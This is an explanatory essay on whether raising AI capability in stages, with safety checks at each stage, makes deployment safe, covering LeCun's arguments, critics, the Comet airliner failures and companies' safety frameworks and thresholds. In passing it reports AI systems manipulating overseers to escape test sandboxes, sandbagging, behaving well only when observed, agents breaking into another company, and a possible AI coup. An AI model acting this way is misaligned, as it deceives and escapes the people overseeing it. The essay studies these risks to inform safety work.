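# Whether raising AI capability in stages, with a safety check at each stage, makes deployment safe

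## What is the proposal to build AI in stages?

Staged development is the proposal to raise the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) step by step, making the system safe at each step before building a stronger one. It responds to the fear that a developer might switch on a machine more capable than its makers, find that it behaves dangerously, and have no chance to correct the mistake. Under a staged plan, the developer would meet each danger first in a weaker system. A system that nobody could make safe would not be put to use.

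The idea can support the modest conclusion that building AI in stages is safer than building it without them. People also use it to justify confidence that no dangerous system will go into use unchecked. That claim is much stronger, since staging could remove a good part of the risk and still leave too much to justify such confidence.

### LeCun's case in 2023

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, defended the idea at a debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. He and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for it. Audience support for the resolution fell from 67% to 64%. The result is weak because the voting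 system broke down and the organizers collected the final votes by email, as Karl von Wendt recounts in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

LeCun set out the reasoning most fully in an interview that The Hub, a Canadian publication, recorded before the debate. He said superhuman AI is "not going to be an event" and that nobody will turn on a machine that then races past human intelligence. In his account, engineers will first build systems that have similar abilities but are considerably less intelligent than people, and will run them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they can shut the program off. Then they will make the systems progressively smarter. He argued that people have agency because such a machine will exist only if somebody deliberately builds it, and that nobody will build it "if it turns out we can't build it to be safe".

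He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, because in each case the technology had not been invented yet. Other versions give the date as 1920 or 1925, but he always uses the comparison to argue that safety work has to wait for a design, and that long, expensive engineering can then make the design very safe. In an online exchange in 2023 he called this "iterative refinement" and accepted that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but not that it could wipe out humanity. He wrote that the worst outcome was that engineers would fail to find a way to make the systems safe and so would not deploy them. One reader pointed out that, taken literally, this puts the risk at zero.

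Aviation became safe partly because engineers could study crashes and change the next aircraft. The same method works for AI only while each failure is small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from.

LeCun also offered a precedent for stopping. In the 1950s, he told The Hub, people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and the United States government funded a large project called Orion. These efforts ended because spreading nuclear material was too dangerous. But he expected engineers to find a way to make AI safe.

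His confidence rests partly on an argument separate from staging, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argued that evolution gave humans this drive because they are a social species, and that engineers will build machines without it. Someone could reject that argument and still favor staged development, or accept it and see little need for checks.

### Cat, dog, human

The stages are often compared to animals. In a viewer's account, *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), LeCun starts with a mouse. Erez Firt, academic manager of a center for AI and the humanities run jointly by the University of Haifa and the Technion in Israel, gave a longer sequence in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* (July 2023). He paraphrased the proposal as starting with a system as intelligent as a cat, then a dog and finally a human, "ensuring their safety at each stage".

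Firt granted that people can build AI in stages but objected to relying on it. He argued that people have always meant to build things safely, yet Chernobyl, sunken submarines and contaminated baby formula happened anyway. He wanted preparation to start early because the stakes are so high, and he thought the promise of caution amounted to a doctor's "trust me". He also raised the possibility that a system could escape its test environment by manipulating its overseers. This is a more specific problem for a staged plan than industrial accidents are, because the plan depends on finding danger in the test environment.

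Firt also objected to what he called the fallacy of imitation. LeCun expected to control advanced systems partly by giving them human-like emotions. Firt replied that human intelligence is only one possible form, and that any emotions a machine had would come from a non-human body and culture. A machine at the level of a cat therefore need not behave like a cat. It is also unclear where current machines rank on the animal scale. Firt reports LeCun as saying that cat-level systems already exist, but LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that the field was still very far from them. These levels may not measure anything, but the argument could use another ordering instead.

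### What LeCun has held since

LeCun's position on gradual progress has hardly changed. He described to TIME a "long, arduous process" of designing more powerful systems with safety guardrails, and said that simpler forms of intelligence would have to come before the human kind. In a 2024 post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he mocked the urgency about controlling superhuman machines when nobody had the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* in February 2026, he still said that human-level AI would not be an event and that progress would be continuous.

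LeCun has held just as consistently that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not the path to human-level AI. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) gave a short mathematical argument against them. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 500 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, so it does not apply to a model that can notice and fix its own mistakes.

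The same slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models do badly. That list is now less accurate, and LeCun has partly revised his view. In the February 2026 conversation he spoke of systems that win mathematics olympiads, and said that they seem to do more than retrieve information when writing code and perhaps in some mathematics. He says they lack a world model, an internal picture of how the physical world works that lets an animal predict the results of its actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build such models at a startup, AMI, and regards language models as a dead end. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. In 2023 he bet that language models would disappear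 within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, and the leading companies are still building language models.

LeCun remains unworried about extinction. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a run of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". His diagnosis, which may well be right, supports the view that careful engineering could contain such systems. It also weakens the assumption that companies will do that engineering, because a leading developer had built a leaky sandbox, and his 2023 plan relies on a sandbox to keep an unproven system harmless while engineers study it.

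### From training to release

An AI model passes through several phases, and a check could come at any of them.

A model gets its abilities through training. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer changes little by little until the model's output comes closer to what its developers want. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a body of text. LeCun's slides give the size of that text as about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to finish. Further training teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Developers do not program each ability separately, so they find out much of what a model can do by trying it. LeCun told The Hub that very large models have properties that are "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

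Developers, and sometimes outside evaluators, test a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. Some tests measure useful skills. Others measure dangerous ones, such as the ability to break into computer networks, or show whether the model can be provoked into behavior its developers meant to prevent. Testing can start before training ends.

Internal use means that the company's own staff use the model, often before anyone outside the company has access. They may have it write software or run experiments, and may connect it to the company's systems to do so.

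Release gives people outside the company access to the model. Usually the model stays on the company's computers and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface (API), so the company can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. A company can also release an open-weight model, which means publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download, but it cannot reverse that kind of release.

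These phases show that LeCun's stopping rule is ambiguous. He said in the interview that people would not *build* a system they could not make safe, but in the online exchange that they would not *deploy* it. Developers often cannot know whether a system is safe until they have trained and tested it, so in practice the rule will often mean not deploying it. This protects the public from a released product but does much less to prevent harm during testing or internal use.

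Staged capability is different from staged release. Staged capability means building stronger systems step by step, with a check before each increase. Staged release means giving one finished system to more people over time, for example to a small group of testers, then some paying customers, then everyone. Staged release can reveal how people misuse an existing model, and it limits the damage while the developer learns, but it doesn't make the jump in capability from the previous model any smaller. A company could do one without the other, either by training a far stronger system in one leap and releasing it very slowly, or by raising capability in small steps and releasing every model to everyone as soon as it is ready.

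LeCun proposes raising AI capability in stages, and he favors releasing models openly. When TIME asked whether Meta should keep publishing its models as they approached human level, his "first-order answer" was yes. He expected the well-meaning majority to stay ahead of bad actors by having better AI. But a check can hold back an open-weight model only before publication, so the tests before then have to be especially good.

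Gradual progress inside a laboratory can also look abrupt from outside. LeCun told The Hub that the public sees a product's release as a singular event, while researchers encountered the surprises two or three years earlier. Regulators and customers who see only the releases see fewer, larger steps than the developer does.

### The argument as five premises

Set out in full, the case for confidence needs five things to be true:

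1. Capability has ordered stages, so that developers can tell when a system has reached the next one.
2. Capability rises in small enough steps that a new system never goes far beyond the last one they checked.
3. Tests at each stage reveal danger.
4. Developers can add safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk from a model, and these carry over to the next stage.
5. A developer without adequate safeguards stops.

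LeCun's later remarks cast doubt on the list. He said in February 2026 that intelligence is a collection of qualities rather than a single quantity, that machines already beat people at a growing number of narrow tasks, and that no series of tests will show when they have become more intelligent than humans. If so, a system may be at several stages at once, weaker than a cat at moving through a room and stronger than most professionals at writing code. There would then be no simple sequence in which everyone could see which stage comes next. Developers can still test for a particular dangerous ability without ranking intelligence as a whole, and the thresholds that AI companies have adopted work roughly that way.

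LeCun's proposed safeguards are part of a design he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system plans its actions by searching for the sequence that best fulfils its task while also satisfying "guardrail objectives", which ensure safety and which the system cannot change. Because the guardrails are built into the design, they would presumably stay in place as the system grew smarter. In 2023, though, he said that nobody had built it yet, "so we don't know if it works". In the same answer he called language models "intrinsically unsafe", and said they would remain so even if, contrary to his belief, scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. His optimism therefore does not automatically apply to the systems that most leading companies have been making more capable, which are of a different kind.

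Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought the main dispute was over the design itself. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), he argued that LeCun's approach would produce human-level systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He also noted that the debaters were partly talking past each other. LeCun held that there is no existential risk because engineers will solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief must always treat their spread as a serious problem, which is partly why they rarely do.

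LeCun's argument about stopping relies on incentives as well as the nuclear precedent. He says people do not want dangerous machines, so nobody gains by building them. Tegmark, however, told The Hub that thinkers had for years advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to write code or teaching them to manipulate people, and that companies had done all three under commercial pressure. This history shows that earlier, vaguer warnings did not stop companies, but it does not prove that a company would ignore clear evidence of catastrophic danger.

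The premises also have to hold at every stage, so LeCun's formula for language models applies to his own plan. Suppose that each check works 95% of the time and that failures are independent. The chance that ten checks in a row all work is then about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the earlier reply applies here too, since a developer who catches an error in time can correct it. Staging can therefore be well worthwhile even with imperfect checks. It is harder to be confident that staging makes deployment safe, because that depends on errors being both noticed and reversible up to the last stage.

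A commenter on LeCun's 2023 online exchange distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". The commenter observed that anyone who holds the second claim has reason to support measuring risk and building institutions that can slow development. On this reading, the two sides disagree mainly about how much warning there will be and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it had no good way to make its systems safe. The commenter thought technical experts should concentrate on the first question, since much of the wider public already doubted that companies would definitely stop.

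## Why might small steps make advanced AI safer?

A developer that raises capability a little at a time can study each new system while lessons from the previous one still apply. Engineers in most fields work this way, and the case for doing the same with AI does not depend on LeCun's design or his confidence about the outcome.

### Staying close to known systems

A safety measure that works on one model may fail on a very different one, so smaller changes between models make failure less likely. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models (getting them to try to do what people want), made this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who holds that people must get alignment right the first time a failure would be irreversible. Christiano argued that no foreseeable way of building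 AI requires a sudden transfer from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn from work done before it. They can build toy models of alignment failures, small systems that go wrong in the way people fear, and test remedies on them. He thinks they can study even deception in advance. Yudkowsky had also imagined systems that hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble. Christiano answered that training favors impressive performance and so works against any system that holds back. Before a model could design molecular machines, he argued, people would see one do something slightly less impressive and have a chance to correct course. This reasoning is weaker for abilities that developers never train for or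 ask a model to show.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, expected future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, which would let researchers develop and test safety methods on existing models. For the same reason, he doubted that a method would work on future AI if it showed no sign of working on current models. This filter is useful because researchers could otherwise defend any failing method by saying that it will work later. But a method that passes may still fail on a stronger system, and a method aimed at a danger that current models do not yet pose has little chance of passing unless somebody builds a toy version of the danger.

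### Time to adapt

Laws and security practices change slowly, and people respond mostly to systems they can see. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that the abilities of existing systems largely drive policy, and that technical work on risk will grow as the systems become risky. Time is therefore more valuable when the danger is near. He guessed that, for technical work, a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023.

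So slowing down early can do more harm than good. If developers leave easy improvements unused, the improvements build up into an "overhang" and arrive together once somebody invests in them. Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better language model agents, which are programs that carry out a task by calling a language model many times, would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 of a day plausible. If later time is worth twice as much, that half day exactly makes up for the day lost, and he described himself as ambivalent about the exchange. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a stronger version of the argument, in which an early start is worth the lost time because it makes slow, continuous progress more likely. The numbers are guesses, and the argument supports what AI companies want to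 do anyway. It also assumes that people will use the later time for safety.

Each generation of models might do some of the safety work on the next. Christiano expects AI to propose ideas and find problems with them well before it can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks that by the time it can, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Barak wants researchers to use AI in this way but does not expect an "AI scientist" to solve the problem. He sees no clear gap between the arrival of such a system and the wide use of powerful agents, so it would have no time to work on safety before those agents spread. He also thinks safety needs many layers of defense rather than one brilliant idea, and that people have to build some of those layers beforehand. Similarly, finding a software flaw helps little without a way to send out a trustworthy patch. He would rather spend a fixed and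 sufficiently high share of computing power on safety throughout. That fits a staged plan better than relying on later help does, particularly since weaker systems may not be able to check stronger ones.

Small steps can also make researchers less cautious. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contrasts slowly mounting risks with the first atomic bomb and the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Those projects had an obvious moment of possible danger, so people could ask beforehand whether to go ahead. When capability rises slowly, researchers may take each step without weighing the risk, because no single step looks dangerous. The paper's guess rests on very few examples, but it is a good reason to set the checks in advance.

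Christiano also worries that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model much larger and more capable than its predecessor, in stages during 2019. In February it published only a smaller version, citing concern that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). It then released larger versions, ending with the full model in November. OpenAI had trained the full model before the first release, so it was staging public access rather than increases in capability.

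In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its newer models through an API, which let it change its safeguards after release. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* describes this approach as "continuous iteration".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the case for small steps. The company says it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can, as arriving in a single moment. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under this newer approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, developers learn how to make the next system safe from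 the current one, and releasing models helps safety because real use exposes problems and gives society time to adjust.

Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release was already iterative. The sequence of releases supports him. The disagreement matters because a company that sees its past caution as a mistake will more readily dismiss the next call for delay. GPT-2 did little harm, but OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019.

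OpenAI has never promised to release everything. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The 2025 document is more specific. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The company also called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. These qualifications are sensible, but they limit what gradual deployment can achieve. The most dangerous models, which OpenAI most needs to learn about, would have the fewest users and so provide the least evidence from real use.

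### When people can learn from failure

The argument for small steps depends on failures leading to improvements, which happens only under four conditions. Somebody has to notice the failure. Society has to survive it and be able to try again. People have to learn something from it that applies to the next system, and they need time to act on the lesson before that system arrives.

The de Havilland Comet only partly met these conditions, and aviation still recovered. On May 2, 1952, it became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. The turbojets in LeCun's comparison did not fail, but the Comet was a large step. According to the British inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. The pressure difference between the inside and outside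 of its cabin was about 50% greater than usual.

De Havilland knew that the Comet went beyond previous experience, and it tested the cabin to twice its working pressure. The rules required only that a cabin withstand one and a third times its working pressure without lasting deformation. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, believed that a cabin that passed de Havilland's test would not fail in service from fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads. The Comet therefore entered service without a full fatigue test of its cabin.

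De Havilland ran such a test in 1953, as concern about fatigue grew. It applied the working pressure to a front section of the cabin about 16,000 times before the metal cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the planned life of the aircraft was 10,000 flights. But the company had used the same section for the earlier test at double pressure, which had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest. Afterwards the corners carried less stress at normal pressure and lasted longer. No Comet in service had undergone that overload, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* puts their fatigue life at only about 1,000 flights.

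A Comet broke up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people, and an Indian inquiry blamed a violent storm. Another broke up near Elba on January 10, 1954, in good weather, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet flights while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely, and de Havilland's designers still believed that the 1953 test had removed any doubt about the cabin. Engineers modified the aircraft to guard against every cause they had thought of. The Air Safety Board then advised the minister that it saw no justification for special restrictions, although nobody had found the cause. Flights resumed on March 23, and sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

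The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate. Investigators put a whole aircraft in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. That aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin failed after another 1,830 simulated ones, again at the corner of a window. The investigators estimated the stress there at about 43,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over a wider area. Meanwhile, the navy recovered most of the Elba aircraft from the seabed, and a piece of the cabin roof showed clear signs of fatigue.

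The crashes were obvious, but the fault that caused them went unnoticed until the tank test. The three crashes killed 99 people, but the industry was able to continue. The lesson applied to other airliners because repeated pressure fatigues the metal of any airliner's cabin. The authorities could gain time by grounding the fleet, but after the Elba crash they let it fly again too soon.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he had known that an earlier overload might lengthen the life of the test section, but had thought the margin large enough to accept the result anyway. The inquiry found this mistaken judgment reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

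Aviation recovered because investigators found the physical cause and regulators wrote a rule to address it. From July 1956, Britain required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. Boeing and others designed their jets so that if one part cracked, other parts could carry the load, which made safety depend less on predicting how long the metal would last. The learning took decades. American fatigue requirements changed "largely based on key historical events", according to an FAA (2011) presentation that marks the Comet and accidents in 1977 and 1988. Barak notes that deaths per distance flown took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold.

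### Where the comparison with AI holds

De Havilland's strength test changed the cabin section in a way that hid a weakness from the next test. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model until it passes a safety test, then citing that test as evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The developer would need fresh tests, much as the 1956 rule required a fresh cabin. An AI company could also face a decision like the one after Elba, with many plausible fixes in place, no known cause and an expensive product standing idle.

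AI developers have some advantages over the Comet's investigators. They can record what a model did and rerun it under the same conditions as often as they like. Copies of a model are also identical, whereas aircraft structures built to the same drawings can differ ninefold or more in how many loads they survive. Developers can therefore learn about every copy by testing one, although a fault in one copy is also in all the others.

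Failures are harder to notice with AI than with aircraft. Barak points out that a general system has no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing, because it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Developers will never hear about some failures, such as a criminal getting useful help. A model might also behave well because it is being observed, which is not a concern when testing metal parts.

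Society is also less certain to survive an AI failure than an airliner crash. When a Comet crashed and killed the people on board, the authorities could ground every other Comet, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Christiano expects mostly gradual progress, yet he thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. Lessons from earlier failures could help prevent such a coup, but people might not be able to learn from the coup itself.

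Lessons about AI may also go out of date faster than lessons about aircraft. The physics of fatigue stayed the same from one aircraft to the next, but an AI developer may train its next model by a new method and find that it has abilities the last one lacked. Small steps help because more of what people have learned still applies to the next model.

Small steps do not by themselves give developers time to find and correct faults. Christiano told Filan (2021) that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. By comparison, the Comet airliner took four years to return to service after its certificate was withdrawn. A developer that releases several models a year would have to find a fault, understand it and test the correction within months, or delay the next model.

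## How do developers turn stages into thresholds and checks?

A developer that is willing to delay a model needs to decide in advance what would justify the delay. The leading AI companies have done this through if-then commitments, which they publish in documents called safety frameworks. Each commitment says that if a model reaches a stated level of a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will take a particular measure. Usually the measure is a stronger safeguard, and the developer holds the model back until the safeguard is ready.

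### From laboratory rules to if-then commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It borrowed its levels from the biosafety rules for American laboratories, under which staff can study harmless microbes on an open bench at level 1 but must use sealed suits or cabinets to handle the Ebola virus at level 4. Anthropic called its levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not establish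 adequate safeguards before the next level.

A laboratory usually knows which microbe is in a sample before anyone opens it. An AI developer doesn't know a model's abilities in advance, so its framework depends far more on tests.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy who has since joined Anthropic, described the idea in general terms in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if a model becomes able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help, or else delay the model. People can agree on such a plan even if their forecasts differ. Someone who shares LeCun's view that dangerous systems are far off can accept the commitment, because it requires little of the developer until the ability appears. But the plan works only if the developer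 notices that the model has gained the ability and then keeps its promise.

### Which abilities count

The current frameworks of the three best-known developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). They cover different dangers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
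| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| Levels | A separate threshold for each danger, with two for weapons | High and Critical | Tracked and critical capability levels |

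Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. A model could therefore trigger a check at one company but not at another.

Of the developers, OpenAI explains most fully how it chooses which dangers to track. It tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The danger must go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Such harms leave society the least chance to learn from failure. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. Some worrying abilities do not yet qualify, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, so OpenAI lists them as subjects for research.

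OpenAI and Anthropic word their lower thresholds for biological weapons similarly. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

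The higher thresholds concern new weapons. OpenAI's Critical level applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, and there may be only hundreds of such specialists.

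Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to judgment. The fixed baselines help more, because comparing each model only with the one before it could miss a danger that built up in small steps. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The thresholds for automated AI research are more quantitative. At OpenAI's High level, a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical level is for AI to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

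Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, and because these gains multiply, the total gain is ninefold. At twice the rate, two normal years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

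Despite these seemingly exact figures, Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady. That is reasonable for detecting an explosion in capability, but it also means AI could be doing most of a company's research without meeting the threshold on pace alone.

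Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for manipulation, which covers models that people could use to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. In April 2026 the company added less severe levels in some areas, called tracked capability levels, which let it act earlier.

### The safety buffer

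A model can improve between tests, so a developer that waits for clear proof of a dangerous ability may learn of it too late. Developers therefore set the threshold for action below the level at which the danger is real. The gap between the two levels is called the safety buffer.

Anthropic's first policy required the company to test for every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training method. It also required the company to design its tests with a sixfold buffer.

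Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *D*. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm should go off at *D*/6. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one test and then grows fourfold before the next. It is then at 4*D*/6, or two thirds of the dangerous level, so the next test should still catch it in time. The remaining margin, a factor of 1.5, has to cover errors in the estimate and any improvements people make to the model after training.

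The calculation requires developers to know roughly where *D* is, and they don't. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that by October 2024 it had found its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict a buffer confidently with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while capability was rising smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. It then replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model. This was honest, since it could not support the number, but it left outsiders with less to check.

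The other two companies build in early warnings differently. OpenAI uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A high score leads to closer investigation or stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early-warning evaluations and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Early warnings give engineers time to prepare only if test scores rise before the dangerous ability does.

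### Why "we cannot rule it out" became a trigger

Passing a hard test of a dangerous ability is good evidence that a model has it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers haven't found the right way to draw it out. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation (trying to get a model's best performance) as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model seems to be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, OpenAI plans either to overcome this or to assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

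One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. Putting strong safeguards on a harmless model wastes money and frustrates some legitimate users, while releasing a dangerous model without them could cause many deaths, so it makes sense to add the safeguards before the evidence of danger is conclusive.

Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its policy in October 2024. The policy now required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, or else strengthen its safeguards, where previously it had relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic first strengthened its safeguards on this basis in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons.

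OpenAI's framework has no general rule worded this way, but the company applied the same standard in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, meant it "cannot rule out" a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks without requiring those protections.

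The standard's strictness depends on what the company accepts as ruling something out. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one. The report was a sensible response to doubt, but a company that finds the evidence uncomfortable can still decide that a subjective judgment is good enough.

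The standard does not apply throughout Anthropic's current policy either. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that AI systems could do serious and lasting damage, so the burden stays on the company to show that they could not. But the threshold for automated research is met only "if we determine" that its conditions hold.

### What must follow, and who decides

At OpenAI's High level, a model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. It must also be protected against theft during development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the framework's entry for each danger, OpenAI also states that it will halt further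 development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, objected that OpenAI had not committed to much because it did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. Both objections are fair. A company that promises to halt until a standard exists can still write that standard when it needs one.

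Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but that under the new version of its safety framework it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger. The old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI now rates a model's ability and its safeguards separately, which makes the basis for the company's confidence clearer.

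Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help novices make weapons, it plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or use better ones. These protections include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges, and defenses against model theft. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that neither use nor theft of its model will make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for such a model but will not guarantee it. It promises to delay developing and deploying the most capable models only under conditions that depend on its competitors, though it says it might also pause in other cases.

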